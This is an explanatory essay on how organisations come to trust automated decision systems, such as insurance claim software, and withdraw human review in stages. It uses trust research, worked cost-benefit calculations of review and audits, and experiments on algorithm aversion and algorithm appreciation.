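# How organisations come to trust automated decisions, and why they drop human review step by step

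## What it means to trust an automated decision, and the stages of human review

An automated decision system is software that recommends or makes decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, change a price, stop a benefit or accept a piece of code. Some of these systems learn from past cases, while others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. An organisation that adopts one usually keeps human review at first, meaning a person checks each decision before it takes effect. Later it removes that check in stages, though some organisations have had to restore it. The pace varies with the system's record, the quality of its data, whether anyone suspects it of serving somebody else's interests, and the law.

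### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a street and a household claims on its insurance for spoiled freezer food. In the oldest arrangement, a clerk reads the claim, looks up the policy and decides what to pay. Software may store the file, but it has no part in the decision.

Then the insurer buys a system that reads the claim and proposes an amount. The clerk can approve the proposal or override it with a different decision, and the insurer pays nothing until the clerk has done one or the other. This is usually called having a human in the loop. Allianz, the German insurer, runs a similar tool called Insurance Copilot. The software flags points that a claims handler might miss and makes recommendations, and the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision.

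After some months in which the clerk approves nearly everything, the insurer sets a limit, say 500 dollars. The system pays claims below the limit by itself, while a supervisor watches the payments and can step in. The human is now "on the loop" for these claims, and larger ones still go to a clerk. In the last step, the insurer removes both the supervisor and the limit. Under this full automation, with the human "out of the loop", nobody looks at an individual decision before it takes effect, although auditors may sample the payments later and the customer may appeal.

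Different parts of a company reach these stages at different times. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company's German pet insurance business fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours. Allianz's Australian business uses a group of software agents for the type of freezer claim described above. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, one agent calculates the settlement and another summarises what all the agents decided and why. A claims professional still reads the summary and authorises the payout. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports that claims reach this final human review less than five minutes after filing.

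The Australian arrangement counts as a human in the loop, but the reviewer works from an account written by the system under review. It is unclear how much checking happens in such a case. This can't be inferred from the names of the stages, which describe only who may act. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person formally decides but relies on the system's recommendation. One of its examples is Poland, where public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

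The same briefing sets out four conditions for oversight to work. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described a further difficulty for a supervisor on the loop. The organisation installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought such a monitor could judge only whether the decisions looked acceptable.

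Ivanov (2022) argues in *Automated decision-making* that full automation fits quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined setting, where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and decisions that demand high transparency should stay with people. The freezer claim easily meets the criteria for full automation. The paper is conceptual and describes what would be sensible, which is not always what organisations do.

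### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system when a wrong decision would do harm. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output or letting it act. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, places trust in the middle of a chain. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Reliance can therefore differ from trust. A clerk who thinks poorly of the software may still approve its proposals because sixty claims are waiting, while another who thinks it excellent may recheck every sum because the manual requires it.

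Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, were writing about trust between people at work, but their model fits the removal of review rather well. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". People weigh this willingness against the risk they perceive in the situation, and they take the risk only if trust exceeds it. Monitoring, on this account, is a sign that someone has declined the risk. The insurer whose clerk approves every payment has so far risked little on the software, whatever its managers may say in its praise. And the same degree of trust can be enough for freezer claims and too little for house fires. (Whether checking pays for itself is a separate matter, and largely one of arithmetic.)

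The model of Mayer and colleagues also includes a feedback loop, in which a good outcome improves the trusting party's view of the other and a bad outcome damages it. With automated decisions, the loop works only if somebody sees the outcome. While clerks review every claim, each override is recorded. Once they stop, the insurer will hear about many of the claims it underpaid, because customers complain, but probably about few of those it overpaid. Mayer and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, where people knowingly take a risk, and confidence, where they no longer consider the alternative. Once nobody at the insurer remembers that clerks used to read freezer claims, its trust has become confidence in Luhmann's sense.

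Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs the task. Lee and See distinguish overtrust, which leads people to use a system beyond its abilities, from distrust, which leads them not to use a capable one. Trust has to match performance for each function and at each moment. An insurer may have good reason to trust its software with claims for freezer contents but none to trust it with claims for flood damage, and a change in the policy wording can make even the first judgement out of date.

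*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a serious objection to basing everything on calibration, which presupposes somebody who knows the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for a freezer claim, where the policy either covers the food or does not. It is much less reasonable where people dispute the aims of a decision or cannot list its possible consequences. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker takes the path that software has correctly identified as the shortest, finds no shelter there in a thunderstorm, slips and suffers a head injury. The software deserved trust on distance, but that is very little evidence of whether the hiker chose well. Benk and Sokol add that researchers often measure both trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour, by counting how often a user goes along with the system, so the distinction is lost.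 They still accept calibration for well-defined problems, which are the ones Ivanov would automate first, so their objection matters most as organisations move on to less well-defined decisions.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are two departures from calibrated trust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice where one would accept the same advice from a person. The definition includes this comparison because it is sensible to reject advice from a bad system. In a 2002 study that Lee and See describe, people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused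 than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI therefore need careful interpretation, since the answers may not match behaviour.

Both errors can occur in the same office. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) examines them together in national security decisions and hypothesises that trust and confidence influence each. It also hypothesises that people rely more on an aid, human or automated, when they are told it has had more testing and training. Experiments can test how people respond after watching an algorithm fail.

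### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Integrity means that the other party follows principles the trusting party finds acceptable. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the trusting party good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". A shortage of any one of these can undermine trust, which they illustrate with a manager who might mentor a junior employee. A brilliant and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use the employee's admitted mistakes to benefit the company at the employee's expense, while a kind manager without ability could damage the employee's career by accident.

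Lee and See adapted ability, integrity and benevolence to machines as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

An organisation's practical worries fit this scheme, though not perfectly. Past performance is evidence of ability, but ability is specific to a domain, so ten thousand correct payments on freezer claims are weak evidence that a system can handle claims for water-damaged walls. Neither scheme has a separate heading for data quality. It fits best under process, because a sound method will still produce the wrong payment if the policy records are wrong, but staff also worry about it as a separate issue. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022), a case study of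 fault routing at the telecoms company Ericsson, lists the quality of the information in fault reports among the concerns it found. Data quality also limits what past performance can prove, because a system that did well on clean data may do worse when the data changes.

The remaining worry is disloyal service, where a decision system or its supplier serves interests other than those of the people who rely on it. A good record does not rule this out. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not trust, and give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. A claims system that cut every payment by a tenth would be just as predictable, and it would also appear to perform well if the insurer scored it on cost alone.

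Mayer and colleagues confine their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with volition. They say a farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Software has no wishes, so asking for its benevolence may seem odd, but Lee and See answer that automation embodies the intentions of its designers. This seems right for claims software, where the sensible question is who set its targets and who pays for it. Strict benevolence is still too much to ask of a commercial supplier. An insurer can instead get a contract under which the supplier profits from correct decisions, but Mayer and colleagues would class that as cooperation without trust.

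People appear to react to perceived benevolence separately from competence. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022) found that people rate algorithmic managers as less benevolent than human ones and trust them less for it, even after controlling for perceived ability and integrity. The gap appeared in supportive workplaces but not in abusive ones, where people distrusted both kinds of manager equally. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them?* (2025) also describes AI managers as strong on ability and integrity but weak on benevolence. These findings concern managers. They may plausibly extend to automated decisions about claims or loans, but neither source tests this.

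The order in which the grounds for trust appear is less settled. Lee and See report an experiment in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with strong faith in its purpose. A supplier's account of its good intentions may therefore win trust before there is any record to look at. Lee and See also warn that trust is fragile when it rests on a single ground.

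### Why slow automation does not prove distrust

How much human review an organisation keeps depends on law, liability and cost as well as trust. An insurer may be convinced that its system beats its clerks and still keep the clerks, partly for legal reasons. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, includes human intervention as a safeguard against fully automated decisions, and takes intervention to require a person with the competence and authority to change the output. The insurer may also keep its clerks because a lawsuit over one wrongful rejection could cost more than their wages. Conversely, an organisation short of money can drop review from a system that few of its staff believe in.

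Who takes the blame for an error also matters. Emerj quotes Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive, as saying that ultimate responsibility for the Australian claims always rests with a claims professional. That may protect customers, and it also settles in advance who answers for an error. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. In both cases, the same automatic controller ran the pump. Trust influenced the decision to hand over control more when participants thought they were delegating to a machine than when they thought they were delegating to a colleague. The suggested explanation was that operators may feel they keep the final responsibility when they delegate to a machine but share it when they delegate to a colleague.

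European insurers show how hard it is to tell why organisations keep human review. RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a law firm's summary of a survey by the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, reports that around 65% of insurers already use generative AI, that 64% of the uses are internal, and that keeping a human in the loop remains a core principle. EIOPA (2026) publicly welcomed the gradual pace and the strong human oversight. Insurers would behave this way if they distrusted the technology, but also if they trusted it fully and wanted to satisfy their supervisor.

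### Whose trust

So far "the organisation" has meant several groups of people. The managers who authorise a system can remove review, and they see totals such as cost per claim and days to payment, while the staff who work with it see individual mistakes. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* reports that some employees at Ericsson opted early for higher levels of automation while others stayed sceptical, and that several similar wrong assignments within a short time could quickly damage engineers' trust. Staff can also undo a manager's decision without saying so, by rechecking everything or approving everything unread.

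The people a system decides about may rely on it without necessarily trusting it. A policyholder, for example, usually sees one decision, cannot judge the system's record from it, and did not choose the software. Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* reports a survey of customers with property and casualty cover in which almost half were uncomfortable with AI as the main decision-maker on claim payments, fraud or renewals. Nearly half also preferred a digital service as long as they could easily reach a human. In the scenarios of *In AI We Trust?* (2019), participants trusted an AI's decision more if people had trained it, but when a human made the decision, the AI's training made no difference. Participants seemed to want a person involved at some stage, though not necessarily in the final decision.

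Loyalty also looks different to the insurer and the policyholder, because a system that serves the insurer faithfully can serve the policyholder badly. Human review does not necessarily correct this. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. The participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who answers to the insurer may therefore do little to help a policyholder who worries that the system favours the insurer.

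## When it pays to stop checking: a worked calculation

An insurer that trusts its claims software and has no regulator to satisfy still has to decide which claims a clerk should read. Reading claims costs money, and clerks miss some errors and occasionally change correct payments. A short calculation based on these facts can lead an organisation to withdraw human review slowly, in stages, even if it has no reluctance to use software.

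### The review condition

Let e be the system's error rate and c the catch rate, the share of its errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. L is the loss from one wrong decision, k is the cost of one review, and w is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. A review saves L when the system has made an error and the reviewer catches it, which happens in a fraction e·c of cases. It costs k every time, and it costs L as well whenever the reviewer spoils a correct decision, in a fraction (1 − e)·w of cases. Review therefore pays if

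e·c·L > k + (1 − e)·w·L

Suppose the system gets 2% of freezer claims wrong, clerks catch 60% of those errors, a wrong decision costs $500 and a review costs $4. Catching those errors saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $500, or $6 a case. If clerks also wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, that costs 0.98 × 0.01 × $500, or $4.90 a case, on top of the $4, so each review loses $2.90 on average. If they wrongly change only 0.1%, that cost falls to 49 cents and each review gains $1.51 on average. The software is identical in both cases, and only the rate at which clerks change correct decisions differs. A count of overrides does not reveal that rate, because someone has to check an override to know whether it fixed an error or introduced one.

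The damage can be large in practice. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, some with a recommendation from a machine learning system and some without. Both groups chose worse than the system alone. The clinicians who saw its recommendations must therefore have spoiled more good ones than they corrected bad ones. When the recommendation was wrong, they also did worse than the clinicians who had no recommendation, so their catch rate was poor too. (The 60% above is only an assumption; researchers have measured catch rates among people who approve the actions of coding agents.)

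The calculation also depends on whose losses L includes. An insurer that counts only its own money has little reason to look for underpayments. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes a similar point about lending, where the lender loses money on a bad loan but the applicant mostly bears the loss when a good loan is refused.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a closely related condition, which they call the verification surplus. Their version has no w, but it includes the cost of correcting an error, since a person has to redo the task and may fail. If redoing a freezer claim costs $20 and succeeds 95% of the time, catching an error is worth $455 instead of $500, and the $6 benefit of a review falls to $5.46.

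### Why the clerks leave in stages

Rearranging the condition shows that review pays when the loss is above k / (e·c − (1 − e)·w). With the more careful clerks, who wrongly change 0.1% of correct decisions, this threshold is about $360. It rises to about $800 if the system's error rate falls to 1%, and to about $2,000 at 0.5%. An insurer that followed the rule would raise its limit for automatic payment step by step as the system improved, without becoming more willing to take risks, and the clerks would be left with larger and larger claims.

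When the system's error rate is below about 0.17%, even these clerks wrongly change more correct decisions than they fix incorrect ones, so review loses money however large the claim. For less careful clerks, this threshold is much higher. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, a clerk who wrongly changes more than about 1.2% of correct decisions does more harm than good, whatever the size of the claim. This assumes that clerks are no more careful with large claims than with small ones, which is doubtful, so the rule probably undervalues review of large claims.

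Within one class of similar cases, though, the change is abrupt. Huang and colleagues study a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is almost always nothing or everything, and a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the choice. The worker weighs their own effort and penalty for failure, and that penalty may be much smaller than the institution's loss. Huang and colleagues show that some workers will then stop checking when the institution would want them to continue, even if they have no automation bias. A manager who sees only results may not find out for some time.

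Automation is gradual because different classes of case stop being worth checking at different times. Where the system gives each case a confidence score, an organisation can divide the classes further by automatically deciding cases above a threshold and sending the rest to a person, as Ericsson does with fault reports. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one, so the cost of a review includes the better review it displaces. In the simulations of *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline reduced the time people spent in control, and the average number of incidents rose from about 5.1 to 6.2 in runs that began with the AI in charge.

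*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, quotes a practitioner who wants people in the loop at the start in the energy industry and hopes to "incrementally release the human" as confidence builds. The practitioner's reason could be nervousness or a calculation of when human review stops being worthwhile.

### How long a record the stakes require

The calculation so far assumes that the error rate is known. A new system has no track record, so the organisation has to estimate the rate from checked cases. Ignoring w, the break-even error rate is k/(c·L), which is 1.33% (1 in 75) when a wrong decision costs $500 and 1 in 7,500 when it costs $50,000.

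The rule of three, a result in statistics, gives the number of error-free cases needed. If n cases contain no errors, then with 95% confidence the true error rate is below about 3/n, because a system with an error rate of exactly 3/n would get through n cases without an error only about 5% of the time. The insurer therefore needs about 225 error-free cases to show that the rate is below 1.33%. The number needed grows in proportion to the loss from an error, so the $50,000 decisions, where the loss is a hundred times larger, require about 22,500.

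High-stakes cases also tend to be rarer. If the insurer receives 100 small claims and five large ones a week, it can collect the record it needs for small claims in a little over two weeks, but the record for large claims would take about 86 years.

Luck also matters. Suppose the system's true error rate on large claims is 1 in 75,000, ten times better than it needs to be. It still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 22,500 cases. A single error raises the requirement to about 35,600 cases, which adds another fifty years at five cases a week. A small-claims system that is ten times better than its own break-even rate has the same 26% risk of failing its trial, but the insurer then needs only about 130 more cases, which arrive in nine days. To an outsider, the organisation would seem to forgive its software quickly for small errors and very slowly for large ones.

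The figures of 225 and 22,500 assume that somebody establishes the right answer in every case. Ordinary reviewers who miss four errors in ten will produce clean records for some systems that make too many errors, and the insurer would need 375 and 37,500 clean reviews to allow for this. The figures also assume 95% confidence, which is a demanding standard. An organisation that began with no view about the error rate, and wanted only its best estimate to fall below break-even, could stop after a third as many reviews, about 75 for small claims or 7,500 for large ones, though 7,500 is still a very long wait.

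### What lengthens the wait

Outcomes may take time to appear. If a lender learns that it wrongly approved a loan only when the borrower defaults two years later, its usable record always stops two years before the present. If the supplier replaces the model every year, the lender may never have a usable record of the version in use.

Old cases also count for less when conditions change. Suppose the policy wording changes every six months and a type of claim arrives 100 times a week. The insurer can collect at most 2,600 relevant cases before it has to start again. Even if it found no errors in them, that would justify dropping review only where a wrong decision costs less than about $5,800. The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. A thousand freezer claims from one storm may all depend on the same entry in a policy table, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand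 claims from different places and months.

Decisions can change the cases that arrive later. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses decision-makers, such as lenders, whose published model changes how people behave and who see outcomes only for the people they accept. For instance, if customers learn that no person reviews claims below $500, the insurer can expect more claims for $490, and its records from before the change will be a poor guide to them.

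### Outcomes that nobody sees

The second half of the lender's difficulty is that it sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

D'Amour encountered the problem while consulting for a company that wanted software to take over small lending decisions from loan officers. He could check the software against repayment records when it rejected people the officers had approved, but not when it approved people the officers had refused, because those people never received loans. Suppose the officers approved 700 of 1,000 applications. The software would have approved 660 of those 700, of whom 20 defaulted, and 60 of the 300 the officers refused.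 The software's default rate is about 3% if all 60 would have repaid and about 11% if none would have, and more data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

A trial that randomly assigns applicants to two groups of officers can narrow the uncertainty about a system acting alone. For example, if one group is more lenient, its records show what happens to people the other would refuse. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that the two groups' records together can give tighter limits than either gives alone, while people still make every decision. Some uncertainty remains, however, until the system acts alone in at least a few cases.

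A careful supervisor can run into the same trouble. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model a supervisor of a machine that recommends, say, whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only when the biopsy goes ahead. In some conditions the supervisor never learns whether the machine is better, and keeps regularly overruling it without ever ignoring it. In others the supervisor may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both work, concludes that systematic overriding need not come from algorithm aversion, since the supervisor may lack the evidence to stop.

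Dropping review creates a similar blind spot, because the insurer no longer knows what it should have paid.

### Auditing at random

A random audit recovers some of this knowledge. Suppose the insurer now pays 100,000 freezer claims a year without review and has an expert rework a random 1% of them at $40 each. The audit costs $40,000, compared with $400,000 to review every claim at $4 each. If the expert finds five errors in the 1,000 claims, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, or about 500 wrong payments a year. The 95% interval, roughly 0.2% to 1.2%, is entirely below the break-even rate of 1.33%, so the decision to drop review looks sound.

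However, the audit is slow to detect problems. If a faulty update pushes the error rate to 2%, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the 83 or so claims audited in the following month will contain no errors. For decisions with a break-even rate of 1 in 7,500, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no errors whether or not the system was good enough. Random audits are therefore most useful for frequent, low-stakes decisions, which are also the ones where organisations can most safely drop review.

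The sample has to be random, because complaints mostly involve underpaid claims, and checks prompted by suspicion cover only cases that somebody already doubts. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, examine insurers that investigate only the claims their model scores as most likely to be fraudulent. Such an insurer learns nothing about kinds of fraud the model does not expect. They propose choosing claims at random in proportion to the score, so that a claim with a predicted 30% chance of fraud is ten times as likely to be investigated as one with 3%, but either can be chosen. In their simulations, an insurer using this strategy appeared to learn the true pattern of fraud, while one that always investigated the top scores could fail to. They conjecture, but do not prove, the general conditions under which the strategy succeeds.

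Auditing refusals is harder. To learn whether its system is right to refuse certain loans, a lender has to grant some of them and absorb the losses from defaults. Most managers will dislike justifying those losses in a budget, but granting the loans may be the only way to discover that the system is turning away good customers.

### Who should have the final say

The review condition treats the catch rate as fixed. Economists who model how decision authority is divided between people and AI treat the catch rate as dependent on that division, because people decide how carefully to check.

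Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a reviewer whose effort the employer cannot see and whose pay depends on getting the right answer. The reviewer's care changes the answer only when the AI is wrong. If errors become half as common, a simple bonus for correct answers has to double to justify the same care, and it grows without limit as errors become very rare. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this, although the cost may grow more slowly under more elaborate rules. So as a system improves, either k rises or c falls, and review stops paying earlier than the fixed-rate calculation suggests.

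Their remedy is to plant errors. A clerk who reads 50 claims a day from a system that errs once in 7,500 claims will see a real error about every 150 working days. If the employer falsifies 1% of the proposals and pays a bonus for spotting them, the clerk will see a planted error about every two days, and the reward for attention will no longer depend on how good the system is. The planted errors have to resemble natural ones, or clerks will learn to look only for the fakes. The insurer could also use them to estimate c directly, which it cannot do from ordinary overrides.

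Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask who should decide when both a person and an AI can investigate the options. In their model, the AI identifies the organisation's best option with some fixed probability and otherwise finds nothing. An employee can also learn what the options are worth by putting in effort, but somewhat prefers a different option from the one the organisation would choose. If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". If the employee has the final say, they work harder but choose a slightly worse option for the organisation. The organisation should give authority to the employee when their interests are close and having authority makes the employee work much harder. It should give authority to the AI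 when the AI is very reliable or the employee's interests are far from the organisation's.

Giving authority to an AI can therefore leave the organisation worse off than having no AI. In the simplest version of the model, suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 90 to the organisation and the best option 100. With no AI, the employee investigates fully and the organisation gets 90. If the organisation gives authority to an AI that succeeds half the time, the employee halves their effort and the expected return falls to 72.5, with 50 from the AI and 22.5 from the employee. The return does not get back to 90 until the AI succeeds about 89% of the time. An organisation in this position should wait and then hand over a great deal at once, whereas the limit on freezer claims rose steadily.

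Athey and colleagues also find that an organisation may do better with an AI less reliable than the best available, or even with one biased against the employee, because a worse AI keeps the employee alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a similar result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which a firm may rationally delay adopting a better system, prefer a worse one, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. The Athey paper is theoretical and gives no example of a company that chose a worse system for this reason. Wharton's summary makes the more practical suggestion of using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

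### The value of waiting

Dropping review can be hard to undo, since clerks leave and those who stay lose practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a department that wants its staff to keep the skill to work without the AI. Staff gain skill when they deal with the AI's failures and lose it when they are not working on cases. If they gain and lose skill at the same rate, they must actively work on 91% of cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and 98% when it fails one time in fifty. The share rises because a more reliable AI gives staff fewer failures to learn from. It would stop rising only if staff learned as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a wrong one.

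When a step is hard to reverse, it can be worth delaying even if it already looks profitable. Suppose an insurer gets 10,000 claims a year of a new type, with the same $500 loss, $4 review and 60% catch rate, and its clerks almost never change a correct decision to a wrong one. The insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the system's error rate is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 4%. Each review loses $2.50 on average if the rate is 0.5% and gains $8 if it is 4%. Weighted by those chances, a review loses 40 cents, so dropping review permanently today would save an expected $20,000 over five years.

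Another year of review would show which case is true, because clerks would catch about 30 errors in the good case and about 240 in the bad one. If the insurer waits and then drops review only in the good case, it has an 80% chance of saving $2.50 on each of 40,000 claims. Its expected gain is $80,000, four times what it would get by dropping review now.

The advantage of waiting depends on how hard it is to restore human review. If the insurer could restore it for free and learn as much from audits as from its clerks, it should stop checking immediately and expect to gain $84,000, minus the cost of the audits. Even if the audits were free, waiting would be better if restoring review cost more than $20,000, and hiring and training a few clerks could easily cost more than that.

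## Experiments on how people react when an algorithm errs

An insurer can follow the calculation above only if its staff read the system's record correctly. Psychologists have studied how well people do this by showing them an algorithm's forecasts, including the wrong ones, and then asking whether they want to rely on it. In the best-known experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose to rely on a person instead, even though that person made bigger mistakes. In other experiments, people took advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person, so their reactions depend a good deal on the conditions.

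### Betting on a model after seeing it work

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. Their task was to forecast real MBA students' percentile ranks in their class from details in their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with each student's true result. Another group made its own forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

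Most people who had no information about the model's performance chose the model. Those who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it, and usually chose their own forecasts instead. Seeing the model outperform the human did little to prevent this. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model make smaller errors than the human, yet the groups that saw both were among the least likely to choose the model.

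In Studies 3a and 3b, the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's advantage was much larger. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. In all three studies, participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger repeat of Study 3a because they had seen weaker results in some similar earlier studies. The effect could be modest. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had watched it bet on it, against 63% of those who had not.

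The table shows how much less confidence people had in a forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5, if they had seen that forecaster's results. (Study 2 is missing because all 206 of its participants saw both sets of forecasts.)

| Study | Choice | Participants | Extra error made by the human | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model or self, MBA results | 361 | 15% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
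| 3a | Model or self, airline passengers | 410 | 97% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b | Model or self, airline passengers | 1,036 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | Model or stranger, MBA results | 354 | 15% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

People did not have to think the model worse than the human to abandon it, so even these small falls in confidence could change their behaviour a lot. Most participants who were equally confident in both bet on the human. In Study 1, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 and in themselves at 2.7. Those who had watched only the model gave it 2.5 and themselves 2.6, so a fall of half a point was enough to remove the model's lead. A slight change of opinion could likewise decide whether a manager keeps or drops human review.

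The participants were right to lower their opinion of the model, because they had expected far too much of it. People in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and that they themselves would get 17. In fact the model got about 6 right and the participants about 2. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and their own still expected 16 and 9. Their estimates were roughly half as high for both the model and themselves, but only their confidence in the model was lower.

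One possible reason is that participants believed people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The human forecasts in Study 1 showed no sign of improvement. Their average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round (among participants who saw both sets of forecasts) and 26.6 in the paid round (among all participants).

In Study 2, some participants could earn money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than five percentiles. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other participants and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was about the same. So staff may resist software most on work they find easy, which is often the work an organisation wants to automate first.

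### Letting people change the answer a little

In earlier experiments, participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether more people would choose a model if they could change its forecasts. In a laboratory experiment, 288 people forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, having been told that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts.

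People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust. When they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 71% chose it, compared with 71% when the limit was five and 68% when it was two. On average, people with a ten-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only five percentiles, and those with a two-percentile limit moved them by 1.3.

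People who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but a tight limit on adjustments also limits the damage. In a third experiment, 818 participants used an assigned method for ten forecasts, learned how they had done, and chose a method for the next ten. Even after seeing their errors, those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, thought better of it and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

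This gives an organisation a reason besides catching errors to keep human review. If clerks resent the claims software, an insurer could let them change any payment by up to $20. They would fix few serious mistakes that way and might introduce some small ones, but they might stop working around the system. In the third experiment, participants had to use the model for the first ten forecasts, as clerks may have to use an insurer's software, and being able to adjust it still raised their satisfaction. But ten forecasts for a small bonus are weak evidence of how clerks would feel after months with a system they had not chosen.

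### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. They gave people numerical advice on questions such as a stranger's weight, judged from a photograph, or the future popularity of a song. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

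Differences in what the participants had seen explain much of the disagreement. Those in the 2019 experiments had no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy before they used its advice, and Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people without such feedback chose the model. Both sets of results are consistent with people starting with high expectations of an algorithm and losing them when they see it err.

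The decisions also differed in form, because participants who receive advice can combine it with their own view, as those who could adjust the model's forecasts did, while the 2015 experiments forced an all-or-nothing choice. Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. Similarly, participants in the 2015 experiments were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares two separate experiments.

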